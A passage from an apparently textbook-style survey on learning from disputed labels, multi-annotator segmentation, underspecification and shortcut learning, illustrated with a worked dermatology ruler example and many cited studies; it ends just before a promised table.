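Soft labels don't assume that a single true answer exists. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) go further and argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the split in their labels is itself the correct target. That is reasonable if the model is meant to predict what people would say, but less convincing if a fact could settle the case. When 60% of radiologists call a shadow a tumour, the chance that a biopsy finds a tumour may be 20% or 90%. Soft labels also preserve mistakes, such as the labels that annotators in the VariErr study later withdrew.

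### What soft labels changed in experiments

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on sentence pairs, the politeness of texts, and small photographs that people had found hard to classify. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), to measure how far the model's probabilities q were from the annotators' shares p. It is zero when the two are identical. Soft labels reduced this divergence by 13% on the sentence pairs, 16% on politeness and 32% on the photographs. The paper gives 32% as the average reduction, but these results average about 20%. Accuracy rose significantly only on the sentence pairs, from 51.8% to 55.3%.

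Training on soft labels minimises KL divergence, so a lower KL divergence is expected. The model may only have become less confident about every example, which could be achieved without extra annotators. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotations each. The alternative that needed no extra annotators was label smoothing, which takes the same amount of probability from the majority class in every example and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With three classes and a setting of 0.3, every label becomes 0.8 for the majority class and 0.1 for each of the others.

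Kohli checked whether each model was more uncertain on the pairs that had divided people more. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing. Soft labels kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20. Accuracy did not differ significantly between soft labels (77.8%) and majority labels (76.9%). In these experiments, soft labels mainly taught the model which cases people dispute.

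Kohli needed about 10 annotators per pair to get most of the improvement in KL divergence, and 20 to 50 for the correlation with human uncertainty to level off. Few hospitals could have 20 radiologists label every scan. With three, the share choosing a given label can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. If experts in general would split 60/40 on a case, three chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tried a different way of using a small number of votes. At the start of each pass through the data, they drew one annotator's vote for each image and used it as an ordinary label. Over many passes, an image whose votes split 60/40 gets the two labels in about those proportions. The average loss is the same as with the soft label, so it is also lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.6. They used 10,000 small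 photographs that many people had classified, and scored each model by its cross-entropy against the annotators' vote shares.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One vote drawn per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |

With five votes per image, drawing votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.560 and soft labels gave 0.586. Drawing votes did better in all five pairs of training runs, but five pairs are too few for the difference to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It was important to draw new votes often. When the program kept each drawn vote for 50 passes, the cross-entropy rose to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to memorise the votes.

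When experts are scarce, researchers can also simulate them. Spilz, Oppel and Munz (2026), in *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation*, started with rules that grade physiotherapy exercises from body-worn motion sensors, such as a rule about how low the thigh must go in a squat. They made 100 artificial raters by shifting the rules' thresholds slightly. Networks trained on the resulting soft labels matched or beat networks trained on the most common label in all four exercises, and the largest gain raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.81. However, they scored both kinds of network against the simulated labels rather than real raters' labels. When they used disagreement among the artificial raters to predict which repetitions had divided real raters, only about 40% of the repetitions they flagged had done so. Some of the others may also have been borderline, because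 each repetition had only three to five real raters, who could have agreed by chance.

### Training on one expert and testing on another

Averaging is harder to justify if each expert follows their own consistent rule. One test is to train a model on one expert's labels and see whether it matches that expert better than it matches the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure*, using two collections of scans that four experts had outlined independently. They trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on each expert's outlines.

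For lung nodules on CT scans, every network agreed most with the expert who labelled its training images, with Dice coefficients of 0.884 to 0.890, compared with 0.853 to 0.868 for the other experts. The gap is small but consistent, and it is better evidence of differences between labellers than the result from 60 intensive-care records, because the networks were trained on 1,287 images.

Results were less clear for MRI scans of cancers behind the nose, with 100 patients' scans for training and 20 for testing. The last row gives results for a network trained on one randomly chosen expert's mask per image.

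| Trained on | Tested on expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.855 | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.755 |
| Expert 2 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Expert 3 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.700 |
| Expert 4 | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.744 |
| A random expert per image | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.745 |

The networks trained on experts 1 and 3 did well against their own expert and notably worse against the others, which Wang and colleagues write is true of the networks in general. But the networks trained on experts 2 and 4 scored slightly higher against expert 1 than against their own expert. Perhaps expert 1 outlined tumours more regularly, which would make those outlines easier for any network to predict. Against experts 2, 3 and 4, the network trained on a random mixture of experts did about as well as the one trained on that expert alone. Only expert 1 seems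 to have had a distinctive way of outlining that a network could learn from this many scans.

### One output per annotator

If experts have lasting habits, a single network can learn all of them. The usual design shares most of the network among the experts and either gives each expert a separate final layer or supplies a code for the expert as an extra input. During training, the loss compares the output for each expert only with that expert's masks. This design assumes that each expert labels consistently, but it makes no assumption about a true mask. The hospital still has to decide which expert's output to use.

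Other versions again assume a single answer. Tanno and colleagues' method from 2019 estimates one true label for each case and, for each annotator, a table of how often they confuse one class with another. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) describes a model that makes one prediction from the image and adds two terms for each annotator: a bias, such as a tendency to draw wide outlines, and a variance for how much that person's labels fluctuate. These correspond roughly to the lasting tendency and the passing states in Chew and colleagues' formula. A hospital could use the estimates to decide whether to spend money on aligning its experts or on making each one more consistent. So far, each annotator has one bias and one variance for all images, so the model can't represent a radiologist who draws wide outlines only around faint tumours.

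### Several plausible masks

Soft labels have a particular weakness when experts draw outlines, because they record disagreement one pixel at a time. Suppose half the experts outline only a tumour and half include the swelling around it. The soft mask is 1 in the tumour and 0.5 in the swelling, and a network trained on it will output 0.5 for every swollen pixel. That output doesn't show that each expert included either all of the swelling or none of it. Sampling each pixel independently from the output would produce a speckled mask that matches no expert's outline.

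The Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, can produce several different complete masks for the same image. It adds a short list of random numbers, z, to an ordinary U-Net. One part of the network takes the image and predicts a range of likely values for z. During training, a second part takes both the image and one expert's mask, and predicts the values of z that fit that mask. The U-Net is trained to reproduce the mask from the image and z. The loss includes a KL term that keeps the two ranges of z close together, so that the first part can later be used without an expert's mask. To segment a new image, the program draws z several times from the first range and produces a mask from each draw. Some of these masks should include the swelling and others should leave it out.

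This method assumes that several masks can be right for one image. It can't distinguish a valid alternative from a mistake, so if experts often miss small lesions, some of its masks will probably miss them too. If the KL term is too strong, the network may learn to ignore z and produce nearly the same mask every time.

The Probabilistic U-Net doesn't record who drew which mask, so a user can't ask for a particular expert's version. *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of random numbers, one for the expert's preferences and one for the ambiguity of the image. A user can fix the expert to get a mask that reflects that expert's preferences, or draw both sets at random to get a variety of masks. They report better results than earlier methods on lung nodules and cancers behind the nose.

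Such models need several experts' masks for every training image, and the same money could buy one mask each for many more images. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. D-Persona, which first learns to produce varied masks and then personalised ones, was trained on four masks for each of a quarter of the images. Its average Dice coefficient was 0.873 on lung nodules and 0.759 on the MRI scans. A plain U-Net trained on the same number of masks, one from a random expert for every image, reached 0.868 and 0.755. Wang and colleagues' own network, which treats differences between experts as noise and outputs a single mask, scored higher than both, at 0.881 and 0.779. However, an average over four experts favours a good compromise, so a network can score well without showing a doctor that the experts disagreed.

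## Why can a model trained on correct labels learn the wrong rule?

Even if dermatologists agreed about every lesion and made no mistakes, many different rules would match their labels on the photographs they had labelled but could give different answers on new ones.

### Sixteen rules for one set of labels

Suppose a clinic records three yes/no features of each photograph: whether the lesion has an irregular border, whether a ruler is in view, and whether the lesion is dark. The intended rule is that a lesion is malignant if its border is irregular. Three yes/no features allow 2³ = 8 inputs. A rule gives each input one of two labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

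Doctors at this clinic lay a ruler beside every lesion with an irregular border and beside no others, so only four of the eight possible inputs occur: an irregular border with a ruler and a smooth border without one, each in a dark and a pale version. A rule has to match the labels on these four inputs but can give any output on the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit every label. Four of these rules do not depend on colour.

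| Photograph | In the training data? | "Irregular border" | "Ruler" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, ruler | Yes | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |
| Smooth border, no ruler | Yes | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Irregular border, no ruler | No | Malignant | Benign | Benign | Malignant |
| Smooth border, ruler | No | Benign | Malignant | Benign | Malignant |

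The other twelve are odder. One of them follows the ruler for dark lesions and the border for pale ones.

All sixteen rules score 100% on a test set from the same clinic, and a million more photographs from there wouldn't eliminate any of them. Four correctly labelled photographs, one of each missing input, would leave only the intended rule. Each would halve the number of rules that still fit, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Without these photographs, the labels provide no basis for choosing between the rules, because for each missing input, eight of the sixteen output "malignant" and eight output "benign".

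The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. The definition of "green" is simpler only for people who start with words like "green" and "blue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman answered that people rely on words with a long record of successful predictions. A network trained from scratch has no such record for "border", and how simple a rule is for it depends on how the network is built and how the image is encoded.

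### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave differently on data from other sources. To measure how much, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters.

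The copies were right on an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, their average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that the trained networks' behaviour on pixelated photographs depended partly on chance, whereas the lower average shows only that these photographs are hard. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also gave little indication of how well it would do on pixelated ones.

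The researchers then trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, against 3,712 in the standard set). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than sampling noise would explain on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), which could easily happen by chance in four tests.

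A text experiment comes closer than these to identifying the features on which models differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are, and the versions matched human scores about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each profession, they measured how much higher the version scored its similarity to the "woman" sentence than to the "man" sentence, and correlated this difference with the share of the profession's workers who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so some relied on gender much more than others.

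Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. In a standard epidemic model with transmission rate β and duration of infection D, early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they determine only that difference. A rate of 0.3 per day with a duration of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a duration of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% for the first and less than 5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

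They distinguish underspecification from cases in which the spurious feature improves accuracy at the training source. A doctor may use a ruler because of something the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. The most accurate model for that clinic then has to use the ruler, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, an equally accurate model that follows the intended rule exists, but the two models can't be told apart by their test scores.

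Retraining a model with different random seeds probably produces only some of the rules that fit the labels. In many experiments, it almost never produces the intended rule, though it sometimes would if the selection were random. Something in the training procedure must therefore favour other rules.

### Why a large feature gets most of the weight

A model with two weights can show one such tendency. Let x₁ be 1 if the border is irregular and −1 if it is smooth. Let x₂ be 3 if a ruler is in view and −3 if it is not. The ruler's values are larger because a long ruler with black markings changes more pixels than a notch in a border does, and changes them more. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "malignant" if it is positive.

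In the training data, every malignant lesion is (1, 3) and every benign one is (−1, −3). The weights (1, 0) classify them all correctly using the border alone. Gradient descent, the step-by-step training described earlier, reaches different weights because each example, malignant or benign, pushes them in the direction (1, 3). So if both weights start at zero, w₂ stays three times as large as w₁. Scaled so that the training examples score 1 or −1, the weights are (0.1, 0.3), since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.

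The ruler supplies 0.9 of that score and the border 0.1. A malignant lesion photographed without a ruler is (1, −3) and scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as benign. The ruler has more influence because its values are larger, not because the border is less reliable. Recording the ruler as 1 and −1 would have made the two weights equal.

The weights (0.1, 0.3) also have the smallest norm of all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is 0.32 here and 1 for the weights that use only the border. This solution is called the max-margin classifier because it leaves the widest possible gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that a linear model trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches this solution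 whenever some set of weights can classify every training example correctly. In 2023, Puli and colleagues attributed shortcut learning to this tendency of training to maximise margins, in tasks where the core feature alone could bring the loss to zero. They proposed loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin instead.

### Why a few conflicting examples may not be enough

If we add a few malignant lesions without a ruler and benign ones with a ruler, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 for the original examples and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 for the new ones. Adding these inequalities gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest-norm solution is (1, 0), which uses only the border. One conflicting lesion among a million others is enough to produce this solution.

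Real training sets usually contain some conflicting examples, but networks trained on them still often rely on spurious features. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives two explanations, and both can be worked out in the ruler example.

One, which they call statistical skew, is that gradient descent may approach the final solution extremely slowly. Suppose that 1% of the lesions conflict with the ruler, and use the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the score on the correct side, which behaves like cross-entropy late in training. The weight w₂ soon settles where the pushes from the two groups cancel:

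99 e^(−3w₂) = e^(3w₂), so w₂ = ln(99) / 6 ≈ 0.77

The weight w₁ keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, because the loss shrinks as the scores rise, and each step shrinks with it. The ratio w₂/w₁ falls towards zero, its value in the smallest-norm solution, but takes about 2,000 times as long to reach 0.05 as to reach 0.1. Until the ratio reaches 0.1, the model misclassifies a malignant lesion with a fainter border (x₁ = 0.3) and no ruler. In such a case, training usually ends too early for the final solution to matter much.

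Nagarajan and colleagues tested this explanation with two training sets built from the same images. In the first, each image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with the feature reversed. In the second, they repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every reversed one. Repeating an image adds no new condition on the weights, so the smallest-norm solution is the same for both sets. But networks trained on the second set lost more accuracy when the researchers changed the spurious feature at test time. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

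Their other explanation, geometric skew, applies however long training lasts. A large group of examples is likely to include more difficult ones than a small group. Suppose that some of the many malignant lesions with a ruler have very faint borders (x₁ = 0.2), while the few without a ruler all have clear ones (x₁ = 1). To use the border alone, the model would need w₁ = 5. It can instead use the weights (1.67, 0.22), which have a norm of only 1.68. These satisfy both conditions:

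- faint border with a ruler: 0.2 × 1.67 + 3 × 0.22 = 1
- clear border without a ruler: 1.67 − 3 × 0.22 = 1

The smallest-norm solution now gives weight to the ruler. A new malignant lesion with a faint border and no ruler scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies it as benign. Adding more lesions without a ruler to the training data would help only if some of them also had faint borders.

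Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to separate real images grew with the number of images. They suspect, but didn't show, that this is because larger collections contain rarer and harder cases. They also proved a lower bound on the spurious feature's weight in simple linear tasks. Let r be the norm needed to classify the conflicting examples by core features, divided by the norm needed to classify all the examples that way. If the spurious feature has size 1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, which is enough to turn a score of 1 negative when the feature changes sign.

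One of their experiments suggests that the danger may be hard to spot by looking at the data. They took a set of cat and dog photographs and tinted most of them blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a network's accuracy still dropped by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation that a person wouldn't see, between the animal and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

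### Simple features

The ruler example varies only the size of a feature, but features also differ in how complicated a boundary they require. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this complexity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that classifies as accurately as possible using that feature alone. A single cut-off is enough if one class always has positive values and the other negative ones, but the boundary needs four cut-offs if the two classes occupy five alternating bands.

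In one experiment, researchers created data with one simple feature, which separated the labels at a single cut-off, and 49 more complex features, which separated them into five bands. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. After training several types of network, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the examples, which breaks any link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all 49 others had no effect on their answers. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

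Shah and colleagues got the same result with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

A preference for simple features can make a network less accurate even on new data from the same source as its training data. In a further experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of the complex ones could predict them all. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong.

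This result is harder to apply to photographs of lesions. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in practice tend to be the simple ones, but nobody can count the cut-offs needed to recognise an irregular border from pixels. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments therefore show that the bias can be extreme, but they do not measure how strong it is in a typical medical dataset.

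### How one feature stops another from being learned

A network can fail to learn a second useful feature even when it has spare capacity. One explanation is that an example contributes less to training once the network classifies it correctly. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class, which is 0.5 when the score is 0 and about 0.007 when the score is 5. If the ruler has already raised a malignant lesion's score to 5, the gradient for learning from the lesion's border is about 75 times smaller than it was at the start.

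Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and described how frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to features of different strengths in *Gradient Starvation*. They proved that, in a simplified network with two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

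A network that sorts points on a plane into two classes illustrates the effect. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers shifted the points to leave a narrow horizontal gap between the classes, it learned to use the horizontal axis alone. Longer training and several standard adjustments made no difference.

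If shrinking gradients are the cause, a penalty on large scores should help, because it prevents the first feature from bringing the loss close to zero. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so gender was a useful shortcut. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. But the researchers had adjusted four settings of the penalty for this task, so the improvement may not transfer to a new task without similar tuning.

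In another experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They also deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so digit shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the training labels more accurately, so ordinary training would have favoured it even without gradient starvation. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalised network had also learned the colour, and did just as badly as the ordinary one when the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour. But its predictions from colour alone were less confident, so digit shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The ordinary network's low test accuracy came more from failing to learn shape than from learning colour.

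In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed which feature a small nonlinear network learns first. In their model, the network's response x to a feature grows at each step by an amount proportional to x², so a small advantage compounds. If two responses start equal but one has a growth coefficient eight times as large, the slower one will have grown by only about a seventh when the faster one shoots up.

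The network learns the spurious feature first if

c³ < s³(2a − 1)

where c and s are the strengths of the core and spurious features and a is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, a match in just over 56% of examples is enough. That threshold shouldn't be applied to real networks, because the cubes come from an activation function that the researchers chose to make the mathematics manageable. The formula does show how the two causes combine. When half the examples match and half conflict, the right-hand side is zero and the spurious feature has no advantage, however strong it is. A core feature that is stronger than the spurious one also wins, even when most examples match.

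### Memorising the exceptions

An overparameterised network, one with enough parameters to fit every training example, can follow almost any rule and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They gave rare groups extra weight in the loss so that all four combinations of hair colour and gender counted equally. Worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network and below 40% for networks wide enough to fit every training example, even though the wider networks had higher average accuracy.

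Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples each rule leaves the model to memorise. In the chest-scan example, the metal marker gives the wrong answer on 40 of 1,000 scans. Suppose that a rule based on the shape of the lesion is wrong on 100, because some lesions are faint. A small network can't memorise either set of exceptions, so it does better with shape if the rare groups carry extra weight. A large network can reach zero loss with either rule, but it has to memorise only 40 scans if it uses the marker, compared with 100 if it uses shape. In the linear model they analysed, memorising more examples requires a larger norm, so the smallest-norm solution uses the spurious feature.

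If this explanation is right, removing examples should help. If we keep 20 scans from each of the four groups, the marker is wrong on 40 of the 80 scans, while shape is wrong on about 8. Sagawa and colleagues discarded CelebA photographs at random until every group was the size of the smallest. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, higher than the best network trained on all of it. This is strong evidence that the balance of the groups matters, since discarding photographs adds no information.

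Giving some examples extra weight doesn't have the same effect in a large network. In the ruler example, counting one lesion without a ruler a hundred times adds no new condition, so the network's final weights stay the same. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, showed that the final solution does change if the loss multiplies the scores by a different factor for each group. They proved that this loss can give a low worst-group error in a linear model if the core features are at least as strong as the spurious ones.

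### Where the explanations conflict

Shah and colleagues' results don't fit a simple max-margin account. In the ruler example, the max-margin solution gives the border a small weight. For Shah and colleagues' data, the widest margin would come from using all 50 features, but their networks used only one. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on a simplified version of the data, relies almost entirely on the simple feature, even if that feature separates the classes by a much narrower gap than the complex feature does. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that these results can be reconciled with a max-margin account because training widens the margin measured on the outputs of the network's hidden layers, where two examples can be far apart even if they are close together as inputs.

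Shah and colleagues' shuffling test measures only how a feature affects the network's output. The network's inner layers may still respond to the complex features even when shuffling them doesn't change its answers.

A model may also learn a shortcut when the spurious feature is no simpler than the intended one. Nagarajan and colleagues chose tasks in which a straight boundary on the core features classified every example correctly, while the spurious feature was sometimes wrong. Networks still relied on the spurious feature. An expert therefore can't assume that a model will use the intended feature just because that feature is clear and always right.

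The explanations also differ, though less than they seem to, over the role of model size. Sagawa and colleagues' title attributes the problem to overparameterisation, but the ruler example has only two weights, and Puli and colleagues found the same tendency without overparameterisation. Sagawa and colleagues report that networks of every size did badly on the worst group when rare groups got no extra weight in the loss. Smaller networks did better only after the researchers corrected the loss for the imbalance, which requires knowing each photograph's group.

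Different causes probably need different remedies. Balancing the groups removes statistical skew but may leave geometric skew if all the conflicting examples are easy. Nagarajan and colleagues consider it an open question whether one method can address every cause. Balancing may not be enough even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can do worse on one of two equally large groups just because that group's examples are more complex for it to learn.

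## Do ambiguous labels increase reliance on spurious features?

Suppose dermatologists get a fifth of the labels wrong because many borders are hard to judge. Whether a model relies more on the ruler as a result depends mainly on how the dermatologists settle doubtful lesions. If they call a doubtful lesion malignant whenever there is a ruler beside it, their errors correlate with the ruler, and the model learns to do the same from their labels. If they instead guess more or less at random, the ruler doesn't help predict the labels, though a large network may still come to rely on it.

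### Errors that follow the ruler

Suppose that half the lesions are recorded as malignant and that the ruler agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time. Suppose also that border and ruler are independent given the recorded label: among lesions recorded as malignant, those with irregular borders are no more likely than the others to have a ruler, and the same goes for benign ones. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that a lesion is recorded as malignant:

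x₁ ln( a₁ / (1 − a₁) ) + x₂ ln( a₂ / (1 − a₂) )

Here x₁ is 1 for an irregular border and −1 for a smooth one, x₂ is 1 with a ruler and −1 without, and a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which border and ruler agree with the recorded label. The ruler agrees with 90% of labels, so its weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If 5% of labels disagree with the border, the border's weight is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, so the border determines the prediction when the two conflict. If 20% disagree, the border's weight falls to ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the ruler determines the prediction instead. The two weights are equal at 10%, where border and ruler agree with the label equally often.

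At 20%, the model that best predicts the recorded labels classifies an irregular lesion photographed without a ruler as benign. Training on more photographs labelled in the same way would only reinforce this rule.

The coloured digits in the previous section had labels of this kind. Colour matched the recorded label in about 85% of training images and shape in at most 75%, which gives weights of 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ordinary training on a standard set of coloured digits with a quarter of the labels wrong.

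Labels from another model can have the same fault. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes training a strong model on labels from a weaker one that had learned a spurious feature. The strong model outperformed the weaker one on all four datasets when rare groups were as scarce as in the original data, but its lead shrank as the share of rare-group examples rose. This may be because the weaker model mislabels many of those examples, so adding more of them adds errors that follow the spurious feature.

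### Random errors

Now suppose the border reveals the true class, the ruler matches the true class 90% of the time, and 20% of labels are wrong at random. The table compares 1,000 lesions with irregular borders under each kind of error. In both columns, 200 of them are wrongly labelled benign.

| Irregular lesions | Errors follow the ruler | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 720 malignant, 20 benign | 720 malignant, 180 benign |
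| Without a ruler | 80 malignant, 180 benign | 80 malignant, 20 benign |

With random errors, 80% of irregular lesions are recorded as malignant whether or not a ruler is present, so the best rule does not use the ruler. A clinic could find out which column describes its data by having a panel relabel a sample of photographs with the ruler cropped out, then comparing the original labels' error rates for photographs taken with and without a ruler.

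This reasoning fails for images that don't show the core feature clearly. If a border is too blurred to judge, the ruler still matches the true class 90% of the time, so relying on the ruler gives the best guess even when every label is correct.

### Why a large model may use the ruler anyway

The best rule is the one that would perform best with unlimited data, but a large network trained on a limited number of photographs can also memorise the wrong labels. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that this memorisation makes the network more likely to rely on the spurious feature, even when the labelling errors are random.

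Their argument extends the one about memorising exceptions in the previous section. Suppose the presence or absence of a ruler matches the true class for 950 of 1,000 lesions. If every label is correct, a model that uses the border has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the ruler must memorise 50 exceptions. If 20% of labels are wrong, the border model must memorise 200 lesions. The ruler model must memorise 230: 190 of the 950 matching lesions, plus 40 of the 50 exceptions, because the other ten now have wrong labels that happen to agree with the ruler.

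| Wrong labels | Border model memorises | Ruler model memorises | Saving from using the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 230 | 30 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

In general, the saving is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of examples, γ is the share in which the spurious feature matches the true class, and η is the share of wrong labels. Qiao and Low's theorem compares this saving with the extra weight needed to learn the core feature. With high probability, the classifier that uses the core feature has at least as large a norm as the one that uses the spurious feature if

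‖w_core‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where the two norms on the left cover only the weights on the core and spurious features, and C is the average cost of memorising one example. Gradient descent favours small norms, so it then favours the spurious feature. Noise makes the condition easier to meet by lowering the right-hand side, and more data makes it harder to meet.

The theorem covers linear models with far more inputs than examples, and assumes that the core feature needs at least as much weight as the spurious one. A simulation that met these conditions used 1,000 examples and a spurious feature that matched the class in 99% of them. With clean labels, an ordinarily trained model classified the rare groups almost perfectly. Adding label noise raised the error on rare groups much more than on common ones, and more data reduced both errors.

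Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, offers some evidence that real networks treat exceptions as this argument requires. Kumar used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. After training, Kumar altered every image in a fixed way and checked whether the network's answer changed. It changed far more often for birds on the unusual background, which suggests that the network had fitted them one by one rather than by a shared rule. Giving these images more influence in a new round of training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. But in data with many wrong labels, the method would probably also pick out mislabelled birds, because the network has to memorise those too.

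The results on photographs are harder to interpret. When Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on the blond-hair task in CelebA. Wrong labels can lower accuracy in every group, so these falls alone don't show that the networks relied more on backgrounds or gender. Accuracy fell by similar amounts with methods designed to resist spurious features, although two of them had clearly resisted label noise on coloured digits.

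Qiao and Low conclude that the failure they describe may be less pronounced in practice, for several reasons. Networks that have already learned from millions of other photographs need less training, which leaves less time to memorise errors. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the intended one. For example, gender may be harder for a network to detect than blond hair.

### Fixed and fresh noise

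Adding wrong labels can also have the opposite effect. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, Seo, Lee and Han (2022) changed some labels at random in every training batch, so the same photograph might have a wrong label on one pass and the correct one on the next. Qiao and Low flipped labels only once, before training. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after adding noise.

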